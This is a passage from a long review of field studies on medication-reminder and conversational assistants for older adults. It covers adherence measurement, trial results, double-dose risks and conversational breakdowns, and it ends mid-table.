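# Conversational and Medication-Reminder Assistants for Older Adults: Reliance, Disengagement and Other Effects Found in Field Studies

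## The assistants, the people who use them and the kinds of study

Conversational and medication-reminder assistants are devices and programs that prompt older adults to do things, answer their questions or talk with them at home. They range from a labelled phone alarm to a cloth doll that chats through ChatGPT. Medicines are a large part of the reason these products exist. *Voice Assistants for Health Self-Management* (Mahmood, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 95% of older adults have at least one chronic condition and 80% have two or more. Many of those conditions are treated with pills, often several kinds taken at different hours. Companies and public agencies also offer assistants as companions for people who live alone, and as relief for relatives who would otherwise do the reminding.

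### What each kind does in a day

The simplest kind of assistant shows a message on a phone or tablet at a set time, reminding the user to do a particular task. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) built a version for people with dementia that runs on always-on iPads in the kitchen, bedroom or living room, so that each message appears in the room where the task is done.

A smart speaker gives reminders by voice. In *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech*, a guide for the British consumer organisation Which?, Crossland explains that carers can schedule an Amazon Echo to announce reminders at fixed times through the week. Models with a screen also show the message, though someone has to learn how to switch the alert off. Between reminders, the speaker is mostly idle until a person asks for the weather or a timer.

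An automatic pill dispenser stores the pills as well as the dosing schedule. The RxPense, the model in *Usability of an automated medication dispensation device and adherence dashboard*, locks away up to 56 doses, enough for two weeks at four a day. It announces each dose with a spoken prompt and a visual alarm, and texts or emails the caregiver (the relative or friend who helps without pay) if a dose is missed. *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* describes the Fookkun, which keeps the pills for each occasion in a film bag on a rotating drum and plays a tune when a bag is due. MedSentry, described in *A Remote Medication Monitoring System for Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, is closer to a supervised pill box. It has 28 lidded bins, four for each day of the week, with cameras underneath and an internet connection to a staffed monitoring centre.

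A reminder tells a person to take their pills, while a check-in asks whether they have taken them. Some systems check in through a speaker in the room, others by telephone. The South Korean operator SK Telecom uses both speakers and automated calls to support older people who live alone, according to Telecompaper's *SKT's AI care service for elderly people wins govt award*.

Health chatbots explain medical information. Mahmood and colleagues built a prototype that adds GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to Amazon's Alexa. It goes through a doctor's after-visit summary aloud, answers questions about it and sets up matching medicine reminders.

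Companion devices combine most of these functions with a character. ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop robot, may remind its owner to take a medicine and drink some water, then offer a virtual coffee in a foreign country, as in WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). The South Korean doll Hyodol greets its owner at the door, sings, gives reminders about meals and medicines, and asks for a pat on the head. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) quotes one of its scripted greetings: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day."

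### One morning dose, step by step

Most of these products rely on the same chain of steps, and each step can fail separately. *Understanding Barriers and Design Opportunities to Improve Healthcare and QOL* (2021) gives the example of a thyroid pill that works less well unless it is taken half an hour before a meal. A daughter might want her father to take this pill at 7.30, before breakfast at eight. Remindful is a good guide to what follows because Lai and Mihailidis traced the whole chain in two homes.

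The daughter first opens an app and enters the reminder, how often it recurs, how urgent it is, which screen should show it and, if she likes, a follow-up question. In an earlier design from the same project, described in *From Checking to Sensemaking* (Lai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 tailored that question to the household. Her reminders may be badly timed if she doesn't know his morning routine well. In one of the Remindful homes, the schedule followed an ideal day, and the man sometimes did the task after the message had left the screen. On a commercial speaker, setting the schedule can itself be difficult. Mahmood and colleagues cite work in which older adults struggled to set a recurring reminder and had to remember to ask for a new one each morning. Some people need help even to install the speaker. When Chen, Lifset and colleagues (2023), in *How do Older Adults Set Up Voice Assistants?*,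 watched ten people aged 70 to 97 install Echo devices, some pressed the picture of a button in the phone app instead of the button on the speaker.

At 7.30 the prompt appears on the kitchen tablet and a voice reads it out. To respond, the father has to be within earshot of a working device and understand that the message is for him. During the Remindful deployments, at least one bedroom iPad stopped working, and a daylight saving clock change caused timing errors. One man responded better once the spoken prompt included his name. Before that, his granddaughter was unsure whether he thought the sound came from the television.

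A reminder app cannot detect whether he then takes the pill, which is the only step that affects his thyroid.

The app can record only an acknowledgement, which is a reply or button press that answers the reminder whether or not the person did the task. Remindful offers three buttons: Done, Do Later and Not Done. People sometimes take the pill but don't answer, because the buttons are too close together or the message has expired. They also sometimes press Done without taking the pill.

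The log records each reply along with the name of the reminder, the time it was due, the screen that showed it and the time of the reply. It doesn't record who pressed the button, which in a shared home may have been a wife or a grandchild. One caregiver corrected the record when she had seen her husband finish the task. A blank entry is even harder to interpret, because the user may have forgotten or been out at an appointment, or the screen may have frozen.

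The last step is an alert, or a daily report of missed reminders, on the daughter's phone. Every earlier error carries through to it. If her father took the pill but never answered the reminder, she gets a false alarm and may have him take a second pill. If he pressed Done without taking it, she is wrongly reassured. Someone also needs time to look at the alerts or reports. In one of the Remindful homes, the wife, who was ill herself, told the researchers she could not find the time.

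Dispensers come closer to recording whether a person took their medication. The Fookkun allows 30 minutes and then telephones a relative or pharmacist with a recorded message. With MedSentry, an advisor at the monitoring centre steps in after the same delay and can check a camera image of the bin. An empty bin is better evidence than a button press, but it doesn't prove that the person swallowed the pill.

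### From scripted assistants to LLM assistants

Suppose the father ate early today and answers the 7.30 message by asking whether he should still take his medication. A scripted assistant matches his words to a fixed set of commands and replies, and his question probably won't fit any of them. An LLM assistant generates its replies with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. It will almost certainly give a fluent answer, which may be right or wrong.

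*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than eight years of studies with older adults and dates the transition to the end of 2022. The speakers in the earlier studies handled one command at a time, waited for the user to begin and kept no memory of previous conversations. The current study uses Robin, a program on Amazon's Echo Dot that connects to a language model on a university-run server. Robin starts a check-in twice a day at times the resident has chosen, uses a profile of the resident's hobbies and the local activity calendar, and can continue a conversation for dozens of turns.

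Many products combine free conversation with preset speech or functions. Hyodol converses through ChatGPT but also has lines that the head of the company wrote after interviewing older people. Robin's users keep Alexa's standard features. Even in a device that talks freely, an ordinary timer may well trigger the reminders, so it matters which part of the device a study tested.

By late 2026 LLM assistants are ordinary consumer goods. Hively reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026) that Alexa+, the generative version of Amazon's assistant, comes free with a Prime membership. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, says that Amazon announced the Japanese launch of Alexa+ on 28 October and that a company speaker at the event said one use was checking that older people have taken their medicine.

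Public agencies are also buying these assistants. New York State's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ free to eligible older adults who have Wi-Fi and can use it in English, Hoodline (2026) reports, and UTMB (2026), a Texas medical university, is recruiting older adults for a study of the same robot. Washington State offers it to some disabled adults who receive care at home under Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, according to the maker's announcement, Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device* (2026). The state has an official category for such products, the "smart care companion", which Washington DSHS, its social services department, defines by "proactive suggestions, cuing and reminders". In South Korea, the makers of the care doll Hyodol say about 14,500 are in use, some on loan from local governments. A rival doll, Chorong-i, is in use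 in 124 local authorities, writes 구 (2026), in *'말벗 AI'에 의존하는 노인들* ("Older people who depend on companion AI"). However, the head of an Atlanta industry group told Green (2026), in *What makes AI useful for older adults?*, that senior living providers remain wary of letting AI talk directly to the people in their care because it can make things up.

Most of the home studies, however, tested scripted assistants, and there are good reasons to doubt that all their results carry over. One is that researchers used to treat a high number of interactions as success, which made some sense when the user had to speak first. With Robin, a resident can hear the morning check-in, learn everything they need and never reply. The log then shows zero interactions, whether the check-in worked as intended or nobody heard it. During setup, one participant asked Zubatiy and colleagues, "Do I have to do anything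 or will it *just work*?"

Scripted and LLM assistants also fail differently. When a scripted assistant cannot help, this is usually obvious, and the person tries again or gives up. A wrong answer from an LLM assistant can sound just like a right one, so the trust or distrust people learned with older speakers is a poor guide to how they will treat new ones. The participants have also changed. Zubatiy and colleagues ran their scripted deployments with people who had memory problems and a partner to help, but are running the Robin study with individuals who live independently in an assisted living community. Comparing the two sets of results therefore cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of who was using it.

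Findings about conversation, trust and attachment are the least certain to apply to assistants built on language models. Findings about dead batteries, badly timed prompts and absent users are more likely to apply, because a language model doesn't affect whether a tablet is charged or a person is at home.

### Mild cognitive impairment, dementia and the dyad

Researchers in this field often call those memory problems mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves most everyday activities intact. Someone with MCI may miss appointments or repeat a question but still shop, cook and pay the bills, though perhaps more slowly than before. In dementia, the loss is severe enough that the person needs help to manage daily life. Some people with MCI develop dementia, others stay much the same for years, and some improve.

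A person with MCI can usually understand a reminder and act on it, so the open question is whether it comes at the right moment. A person with dementia may not recognise that the reminder is meant for them, or may be certain that they have already done the task. The Remindful homes were those of people with dementia, so they are a better guide to how a reminder system can fail than to how often it would fail for someone with MCI.

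Studies of both conditions often enrol dyads, meaning an older adult and a caregiver whom researchers study together. Someone has to enter the schedule and receive the alerts, often the caregiver, who can also describe weeks of use that the older adult may not remember. Zubatiy and colleagues also wanted to see what happened to the care arrangement as a whole, in which the partner is often old too and less and less able to keep up. They pictured the assistant making up for the growing shortfall in care.

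Studies of dyads leave out older adults who have no caregiver, yet South Korean authorities are giving dolls and speakers specifically to people who live alone. Studying dyads also makes it harder to tell who benefits, because a reminder that a wife hears and acts on counts as a success for the pair even if her husband never notices the device.

### What researchers measure and what each design can show

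Adherence is the extent to which people take medicines in the prescribed amounts and at the prescribed times. Researchers estimate it from pill counts, electronic containers or people's own reports. Engagement is how often a person responds to the assistant or starts an exchange with it. Reliance is acting on the assistant's prompts or answers instead of one's own memory or judgement, whether or not this is wise. Disengagement is a lasting fall in use, whatever the reason. None of these can be inferred from another, because a person may chat with a device all day and still skip the pills, or stop using it because taking them has become a habit.

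Much of the evidence comes from field deployments, in which people use the assistant in their own homes for weeks or months, usually without a comparison group. The Remindful study lasted four weeks in one home and eight in the other. Zubatiy and colleagues gave a total of 26 dyads a commercial speaker for ten weeks each. This design is the best for finding out at which step things go wrong and what people think of the assistant, including things no researcher thought to ask about. Without a comparison group, however, it cannot show that the assistant caused a change. If a man takes his pills more regularly in week eight, the reason may be the device, the researchers' visits or a new prescription. Lai and Mihailidis therefore make no claim about clinical effectiveness.

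Researchers run a pilot trial before a larger one to learn whether people will join, whether the equipment keeps working and whether participants fill in the questionnaires. Some pilots, including the MedSentry study, also assign people to groups at random, but they are generally too small to show whether the assistant works. For example, if 16 of 20 people with the assistant took their pills properly, compared with 12 of 20 without it, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error would be about 28 points either way, so the result would fit anything from a modest harm to a very large benefit. With 200 people in each group and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 9 points.

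A full randomised trial has at least that many participants, and its researchers name the main outcome in advance. Because chance decides who gets the assistant, a clear difference between the groups at the end is good evidence that the assistant caused it. However, the trial tests the whole package. If that includes an installer, a helpline and an advisor who telephones after 30 minutes, researchers cannot tell from the average result how much of the benefit came from the assistant itself. Participants also know whether they have the assistant, which can affect their answers about loneliness or strain. A large trial also takes years, so the maker may replace a scripted assistant with an LLM one before the results appear.

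## Taking medicines as prescribed: missed doses and extra doses

Adherence depends on how much of a medicine people take and when they take it. Shade, Rector and Kupzyk (2021), in *Voice Assistant Reminders and the Latency of Scheduled Medication Use*, divide it into starting a medicine, taking it as directed, and stopping. Reminders mostly help with taking it as directed, when someone means to take a pill but forgets. They do little for people who skip pills on purpose. In *The feasibility of determining the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of medication organisation devices*, Bhattacharya, Aldus and colleagues (2016) screened English patients aged 75 and over, and about a quarter gave answers suggesting they sometimes left out medicines deliberately.

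### How researchers count doses

Several of the main trials use a pill count. A researcher counts the pills left over at a visit, works out how many have gone since the last one, and applies a formula, given here as it stands in Anderberg, Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of the Digital Platform Support Monitoring and Reminder Technology*:

adherence (%) = (pills taken ÷ pills prescribed) × 100

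When adherence is calculated as pills taken divided by pills prescribed, extra doses can cancel out missed ones. Suppose a woman should take one pill a day for 30 days. She misses four days and takes two pills on each of four others. She has taken 22 + 8 = 30 pills, so her adherence is 100%, even though she took the right dose on only 22 days (73%).

The formula also works only if she swallowed every missing pill and took none from anywhere else, and neither is safe to assume. Bhattacharya and colleagues found 61 people with surplus medicines for blood pressure or heart failure, on average enough for another 229 days. Someone with seven months of spare pills can take one from an old box without affecting the count.

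A recording cap is a bottle top with a chip that logs the time of each opening. It would show the four days when the woman never opened her bottle. It would show her doubled doses only if she opened the bottle twice, because it doesn't record how many pills she takes out. The cap also works only if people keep their pills in the special bottle. Shade and colleagues had participants' old bottles filled with mints so that anyone who reached for the wrong bottle would notice. People who know that a chip is timing them may also take more care than usual.

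Asking people about their adherence is cheaper, but questionnaires typically overestimate it, according to *Machine Learning and Medication Adherence* (Bohlmann, Mostafa and Kumar, 2021), a review of 43 studies. Pharmacy records may overestimate it too, since people don't always take the medicines they collect. *Supporting the Medication Adherence of Older Mexican Adults Through External Cues* (Zárate-Bravo, García-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020) found no clear relation between questionnaire scores and pill counts. One woman in that study said she never forgot her pills, but her husband contradicted her. Extra doses can also go unreported, since someone who takes a second pill because she has forgotten the first could hardly report the double dose.

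Replies to the assistant are the weakest of these measures. People sometimes press Done without taking the pill, as happened in the Remindful homes, and a missing reply doesn't show whether they took it. Corbett, Combs and colleagues (2021), in *Medication Adherence Reminder System for Virtual Home Assistants*, tested a smart-speaker program called MedBuddy with 25 women who took the contraceptive pill. On average they replied on about half of the days, and only one reported a missed pill. Counting the days without a reply as missed doses would put adherence at about 50%, while excluding those days would put it close to 100%.

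### SMART4MD: 18 months with a reminder app

SMART4MD is a tablet app for people with mild memory problems. It has medicine and appointment reminders, a calendar, photographs and memory games, and can share health information with relatives. It sends prompts but does not hold a conversation, so it is closer to a phone alarm than to an LLM assistant.

*Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the app with 1,078 pairs of participants in Spain and Sweden. Of these, 537 pairs received the app on top of usual care and 541 had usual care alone. The older participants had mild cognitive impairment, were about 75 on average and managed their own medicines. A nurse spent an hour and a half teaching each pair in the app group to use the tablet.

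At 6, 12 and 18 months, nurses counted pills for the two medicines each person took most often, covering the previous 30 days. A person counted as adherent only if the count for each drug was between 80% and 110% of the number prescribed, a range Anderberg and colleagues had set in the trial's protocol. For a once-daily pill, that is 24 to 33 pills in 30 days. The woman with four missed and four doubled days would count as adherent, and so would someone who skipped every fifth day.

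| Visit | People counted (app / usual care) | Adherent to both drugs, app | Adherent to both drugs, usual care | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 187 / 221 | 42% | 40% | 3 points (−7 to 12) |
| 12 months | 123 / 160 | 45% | 49% | −4 points (−15 to 8) |
| 18 months | 139 / 157 | 47% | 39% | 9 points (−2 to 20) |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't settle whether the app helps people take their medicines. The 18-month result favours the app most. A true effect of 9 points would be worth having, because about one more person in eleven would take both drugs properly, but the confidence interval runs from slight harm to a large benefit. At 12 months the app group was behind.

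One reason is that the nurses had usable pill counts for only 296 people at 18 months. Anderberg and colleagues had calculated that the trial needed 1,174 people, allowing for dropouts, to detect the improvement in adherence they hoped for. Many participants had left the trial. Others said they took no medicines, or had pills that the nurse thought impossible or inappropriate to count, and the researchers excluded anyone whose prescription had changed.

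Low use of the app may be another reason. Half of the users opened it 125 times or fewer in the first year, which is at most about once every three days. The researchers recorded only launches, so they cannot tell who saw a medicine reminder. Ghani and colleagues cite interviews with 16 participants, who did not find the reminders useful. A reminder that people liked better might have had more effect, but this trial can't show that.

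Although the trial's results were weak, its data give some idea of how common poor adherence is. Fewer than half of the participants in either group were adherent to both drugs at any visit, even though the nurses counted only the two medicines each person took most often, which are probably the easiest to remember. The figures don't separate people who took too few pills from those who took too many.

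The app group did slightly better on quality of life, the trial's main outcome. At 18 months it scored 0.75 points higher (95% interval 0.07 to 1.42; P=.03) on a scale from 13 to 52. This difference is smaller than moving one of the 13 answers up a step, say from "fair" to "good". The score combined the older person's ratings with the caregiver's, and gave the older person's twice the weight.

Even that small gain depends on the method of analysis. Ghani and colleagues found it with a statistical model that used the scores from every visit. The protocol had specified a different test, which compares the change in each group's average between the start and 18 months, then reshuffles the group labels thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. That test gave a difference of 0.32 points (−0.50 to 1.14; P=.45), which is no evidence of a benefit. The researchers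 report it as a sensitivity analysis, but it deserves more weight because they chose it before they had any results. Participants also knew whether they had the tablet, which may have affected their answers.

The app made no detectable difference to caregiver burden. At 18 months caregivers scored 7.1 with the app and 7.6 without it (P=.32) on a short form of the Zarit Burden Interview, which runs from 0 to 48. A score of 17 or more counts as high burden, so most of these caregivers probably had little strain to relieve.

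About 40% of the pairs in each group had dropped out by 18 months, twice the planned rate. Those who left had worse memory scores at the start than those who stayed. The results therefore apply best to people with milder memory problems, who may need reminders least.

### Voice reminders, displays and pillboxes

Studies of spoken reminders are much smaller. Shade and colleagues gave Google Home Mini speakers to 15 adults with chronic pain and randomly picked five to also use bottle caps that recorded each opening. The five were women aged 56 to 80 with no cognitive impairment. Over four weeks they took between 82% and 100% of their scheduled painkillers. They opened the bottle an average of 55 minutes before or after the reminder. They opened it within half an hour of 107 of the 168 reminders, and within five minutes of only 25.

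Participants varied widely around the average, with one woman typically 17 minutes off and another four and a half hours off. The woman with the longest gap had strong concerns about pain medicines, and pain interfered only mildly with her life. She may have heard the speaker and decided to wait. The study shows that caps can time doses in ordinary homes, but with five people and no comparison group, it doesn't show that the speaker improved anything.

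Whether 55 minutes matters depends on the drug. It would matter for the thyroid pill that has to be taken half an hour before breakfast. *Intake reminders are effective in enhancing adherence to direct oral anticoagulants*, a trial with stroke patients on drugs that prevent blood clots, counted a once-daily dose as on time if the patient took it within six hours of the usual hour, and a twice-daily dose within three. A difference of 55 minutes would not have mattered there. The researchers compared periods with and without an alarm and found that the alarm improved adherence. All the patients also had a pillbox and a session in which a pharmacist reviewed their dosing records with them. People who have had a stroke may also be unusually willing to act on an alarm.

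MedBuddy is more like the smart speakers that older people have at home, but its testers were women students with an average age of about 22. It gave up to three alerts, 15 minutes apart, and stopped when the woman said she had taken her pill. After 60 days the women reported missing fewer pills than before, though they were no better at taking them within the same two hours each day. All of them had already been using a reminder, usually a phone alarm. If a woman took her pill late in the evening, MedBuddy could log it under the next day and cancel the next day's alerts, which would be a concern for forgetful older users.

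Zárate-Bravo and colleagues tested 16 older adults with mild cognitive impairment in Mexicali. Half received a tablet showing a parakeet in a cage. The bird whistled when a medicine was due and grew over the day as the person took each dose. To record a dose, the person held the pill container against the tablet. Adherence in this group, measured by pill counts, rose from 80.9% to 96.0% over five weeks with the display, then fell to 76.7% after the researchers took it away.

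Adherence also rose among the other eight people, who had no display, from 79.9% to 88.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed this rise to their weekly visits and to a basket they had handed out for sorting the week's medicines. The visits and the basket could therefore account for more than half of the improvement in the display group. The display group also received about $14 a week for taking part, twice as much as the others.

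Bhattacharya and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They chose people who had accidentally missed some doses during a three-week count. In the eight-week trial that followed, average adherence was 97% with pill organisers and 95% with ordinary packaging, so there was almost no room for the organisers to improve it. Some of these people may have missed more doses than usual during the count, but taking part in a study also seems to be a fairly good reminder to take medicines.

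Older adults who don't get the new device may also have their own way of managing their pills. In the English trial, 35% of the patients who completed the first questionnaire already used a pill organiser, and others sorted their pills into shot glasses or ice-cube trays. In *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system*, a pilot trial with older adults, Arain, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) let the comparison group keep whatever method they had. This is the fair comparison for a family deciding whether to buy a dispenser, but it makes a benefit harder to show than a comparison with no help at all.

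The largest trial of simple reminder devices, REMIND, excluded older people. *Effect of Reminder Devices on Medication Adherence* (Choudhry, Krumme and colleagues, 2017) reports on 53,480 Americans aged 18 to 64 who were not taking their medicines regularly. The trial tested a standard pillbox, a bottle cap with a digital timer and a strip of toggles that attaches to the bottle. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence-based therapy*, a review of work on diabetes and heart disease, reports that none of the devices had made a significant difference to adherence after 12 months. Clinical Edge reports that among people with chronic diseases, 15.1% of those without a device reached good adherence, compared with 15.1% to 16.3% of those with one. Choudhry and colleagues suggested that the devices might do more if something ensured that people used them.

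REMIND is good evidence that giving people a cheap device achieves little by itself. It provides weaker evidence about assistants that speak at the right moment, and little about people in their eighties, who may forget for different reasons.

Limited evidence suggests that conversation helps. A review by Bohlmann and colleagues found three controlled studies of conversational reminder or coaching programs, two of which reported better adherence. A program that sent text messages about refills led to 14% more refills than traditional reminders, and adherence among people with breast cancer who used a chatbot was 20% higher than in the comparison group. A coaching app for people with high blood pressure made no significant difference. None of the three programs was specifically for older adults, and the chatbot data came from patients' replies, which can be inaccurate. The review's search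 ended in April 2020, before today's LLM assistants existed.

### Taking a dose twice

A reminder can lead someone to take an extra dose. Suppose a man wakes early and takes his blood pressure pill at seven, but nothing records it. At 7.30 the kitchen screen shows a reminder to take the pill. He can't remember whether he has, so he takes another. If the reminder repeats every 15 minutes until he answers, he has more chances to make the same mistake.

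Taking a pill before the reminder is not unusual. In Shade and colleagues' study, some women with no memory problems opened the bottle early. An early pill leads to a double dose if the person forgets within the half hour that they took it, which is more likely with mild cognitive impairment and even more likely with dementia.

Even a check-in, which asks whether a person has taken a pill before telling them to take it, can lead to an extra dose. If they have forgotten taking the seven o'clock pill, they will answer "no" and take another. A pill organiser helps more because they can see that the morning compartment is empty. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time should prevent extra doses of the pills inside it, but not of pills from old boxes in the cupboard.

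People sometimes take extra doses. Zárate-Bravo and colleagues found signs of this both with and without the parakeet display, and nothing to suggest that people knew they were doing it. Some of these signs may be counting errors by the research assistants. But for one participant in the display group, the pill count and the display's log were both above 100%, which makes a counting error less likely. A near-perfect group average may therefore partly reflect people who took too much.

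None of these studies showed that a reminder caused an extra dose. People without the display also took extra pills, and groups of eight are far too small to compare the rates. REMIND was large, but it can't settle the question either. PsychiatryOnline (2017) quotes one of the researchers on what their data could not answer: "Did it prevent double dosing, for example?" The devices might have made pill-taking safer or less safe without changing average adherence. In SMART4MD, someone who took 10% too many pills still counted as adherent.

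A reminder could plausibly lead someone to take a second dose, but there is almost no evidence on how often this happens. To measure it, a study would have to record the time and amount of each dose and the time of each reminder, then look for second doses soon after a reminder. A monthly pill count cannot detect this pattern because it doesn't record when each dose was taken.

The consequences of extra doses depend on the medicine. Shade and colleagues point out that older kidneys clear some painkillers more slowly, so doses taken too close together can cause stronger side effects. Some of these drugs cause dizziness and drowsiness. Taking too much of a pill that lowers blood pressure or blood sugar can lead to a fall or a hypoglycaemic episode, in which blood sugar drops dangerously low.

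### When someone who skipped pills starts taking them all

A person can also be harmed by taking exactly what the doctor prescribed. Suppose a man is prescribed 10 mg of a blood pressure drug a day but takes it only seven days in ten, an average of 7 mg a day. His blood pressure stays high, so his doctor, who doesn't know about the missed pills, doubles the dose. This raises his actual average to 14 mg. Then his family buys a dispenser, and he starts taking every pill. He now gets 20 mg a day, almost three times what he was taking a few months earlier.

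Bhattacharya and colleagues' trial is the main reason to take the possible risk from pill organisers seriously. Of the 25 people who started the trial, 13 had their medicines in pill organisers (plastic trays or blister packs divided by day and time) and 12 had them in the usual packaging. Five of the 13 came to some harm within about two months, and none of the 12 did. If the organisers had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (P=.039).

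The researchers call a link with the organisers "probable". Their case records give a more mixed picture:

| Person | What happened | Adherence before and during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 90 | Fell, broke a hip and died in hospital | 79%, then 76% |
| Woman, 84 | Fell in the garden and broke a hip | 86%, then no data |
| Woman, 81 | Fell and was bruised | 96%, then 93% |
| Man, 96 | Hypoglycaemic episode | 86%, then 96% |
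| Woman, 76 | Felt unwell, then was stuck in the bath for 12 hours | 85%, then 98% |

If the organisers did harm by making people take more medicine, adherence should have gone up. It went up in two of the five cases and down slightly in two others, and the change in the fifth is unknown. The family doctors of the two people who broke a hip thought the falls had other causes, because one patient was increasingly frail and the other had tripped.

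The 96-year-old man is the most convincing case. He had not been taking his diabetes pills properly, his blood sugar was poorly controlled, and his doctor had recently raised the dose. After he got an organiser, he took more of his pills and had a hypoglycaemic episode. His doctor agreed that the two might be connected.

The statistical result also depends on very few events. If one person in the other group had come to harm, the P value would have been about .16. Without the two hip fractures that the doctors thought were unrelated, it would have been about .22. The trial was not designed to look for harm, and the researchers learned of the events haphazardly, from a pharmacist, a ward nurse, a comment on a satisfaction questionnaire, a chat during a visit and, after the study, social services records. They could easily have missed others in either group.

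In their review of earlier work, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that some studies of organisers reported more hospital admissions among users, while others reported better health. Most of the studies were of poor quality. Watson, Aldus and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices*, also report little evidence for the routine use of organisers. SMART4MD could have been a much larger test of the danger, but its outcomes did not include falls or hypoglycaemia.

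The case that suddenly taking every prescribed dose can hurt people is stronger than the case that reminders cause double doses, because the pharmacology is straightforward and at least one patient's history fits it closely. How often this harm occurs is unknown. The organisers in the trial had no alarm, voice or screen, but any assistant that gets someone to take more of their medicine could cause the same harm, whether it follows a script or runs on a language model. The danger should be greatest for people who had been skipping many pills, who also have the most to gain from taking them.

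Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that a doctor review all the doses before someone starts using an organiser, especially doses of blood pressure and diabetes drugs, and watch the patient closely afterwards. To do this, the doctor needs to know how much of each drug the patient is actually taking. The prescription won't show this, and the patient may not know, but a relative could count the pills for three weeks before switching the assistant on.

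## When the conversation fails: breakdowns and repairs

An assistant that asks whether someone has taken a medicine sometimes can't interpret the answer. A breakdown is an exchange in which the assistant's reply doesn't help the person do what they were trying to do. A repair is anything the person or the assistant does to recover from a breakdown, such as repeating a request, rewording it or asking what the other meant.

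A conversation can break down with or without a speech-recognition error, in which the device gets the words wrong. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, recorded both kinds of breakdown in people's homes. When a man asked about Joe Biden's family, his Amazon speaker misheard this as "virus family" and described the Mayaro virus. When a woman said "I took my medicine", the speaker got every word right but replied that it didn't know that. Occasionally a device mishears a word but still gives a suitable reply, and no breakdown follows.

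Studies of breakdowns mostly miss wrong answers that sound right, because researchers look for failures that show in the conversation. If an assistant tells a man that he has already taken his pill when he hasn't, the conversation goes smoothly and he has no reason to attempt a repair.

### MATCHA: asking "Have you taken it yet?"

The most detailed study of breakdowns in conversations about medicines concerns MATCHA, a scripted program for the Google Home Hub, a smart speaker with a screen. Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues designed it with people who had mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers, all from a year-long hospital programme (*A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults*, 2022).

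The researchers first held two focus groups, with 18 and 12 dyads. Some people set so many alarms that they couldn't remember what each one was for. In a later session, 18 participants filled in the speech bubbles in a storyboard about Rosey, the robot housekeeper from the cartoon *The Jetsons*. One man said he sometimes took his medicine when his phone alarm rang, and his wife then told him he had already taken it. Another participant wanted Rosey to ask about the pills "because that way I can think about it or ask my wife". A question gives someone a reason to check the pillbox first, which might prevent an extra dose. Participants also wanted to keep their pillboxes and sticky notes, so MATCHA had to work alongside them.

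The finished prompt greeted the person by name, announced that "it's time to take your medication" and then asked "Have you taken it yet?" It was therefore partly a reminder, despite the aim of replacing reminders with check-ins. What happened next depended on the reply:

| The person's reply | What MATCHA did |
|---|---|
| Yes | Played cheers and praised the person |
| No | Offered to ask again later and helped to set a time |
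| Can't remember, or needs to look | Suggested checking the pillbox, waited, then continued as for yes or no |
| Taking it now (added after four weeks) | Praised the person and ended the exchange |
| Anything else | Said that it hadn't understood |
| No reply | Sent a notification to both partners' phones |

MATCHA's script recognised more than 200 different replies, but its designers had not allowed for people saying that they would take the pill now, a natural reply to a reminder. For the first four weeks, MATCHA treated this reply as unintelligible.

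### Why the response rate rose

Seven dyads used MATCHA for four weeks, and five of them used a redesigned version for another sixteen weeks. Participants answered 84 of 476 prompts (18%) in the first phase and 760 of 1,120 (68%) in the second.

Part of the rise came from losing two dyads. One man had five check-ins a day, which he and his wife found tiresome, and the other couple were travelling for the summer. The two dyads were scheduled for 196 of the first 476 prompts and seem to have answered only about eight. Without them, the first figure is 27%, so their departure explains about 9 of the 50 percentage points. The other 41 points reflect a change among the five dyads who stayed.

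The cause of that change is harder to establish. Between the phases, Mathur and colleagues cut eight seconds of cheering and clapping to a two-second cheer, allowed more time for a reply, added buttons on the screen, and began sending phone notifications at every check-in. The buttons accounted for between 20% and 35% of each dyad's replies. Even without those replies, the response rate would have been at least 44%, so the buttons can't fully explain the increase. The rate jumped as soon as the second phase began, which fits the redesign better than a slowly forming habit. But contact with the researchers may also have contributed, since they had just interviewed everyone, and replies rose again in the last weeks, when they were arranging the final interviews.

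The percentages are approximate. The totals of 476 and 1,120 equal the number of scheduled check-ins, so they include times when nobody was home, such as around the Fourth of July. On the other hand, Zubatiy and colleagues, several of whom worked on MATCHA, later wrote that many conversations grew longer because people tried to repair them. If the logs counted some of these attempts separately, people answered fewer than 760 of the prompts.

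Participants liked MATCHA from the start. After the first phase, the older adults gave it 85 out of 100 on a modified usability questionnaire and the caregivers gave it 86, although they had left more than four-fifths of the prompts unanswered. All five remaining dyads were still using it after about 55 weeks. They were a favourable group, though, because the researchers had picked people who already used the speaker a good deal, and most came from well-off households.

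Mathur and colleagues counted replies but did not measure the doses people took. They suggest that MATCHA may make accidental double doses less likely, which is plausible because some people recalled in interviews that they had checked the pillbox before answering. But without a pill count or a bottle cap that records openings, the study can't show that anyone missed fewer doses or took fewer extra ones. The researchers left the use of a pillbox with sensors for later work.

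### What went wrong in 324 exchanges

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, went back to the same logs and found breakdowns in 324 of the 844 exchanges (38%). They sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
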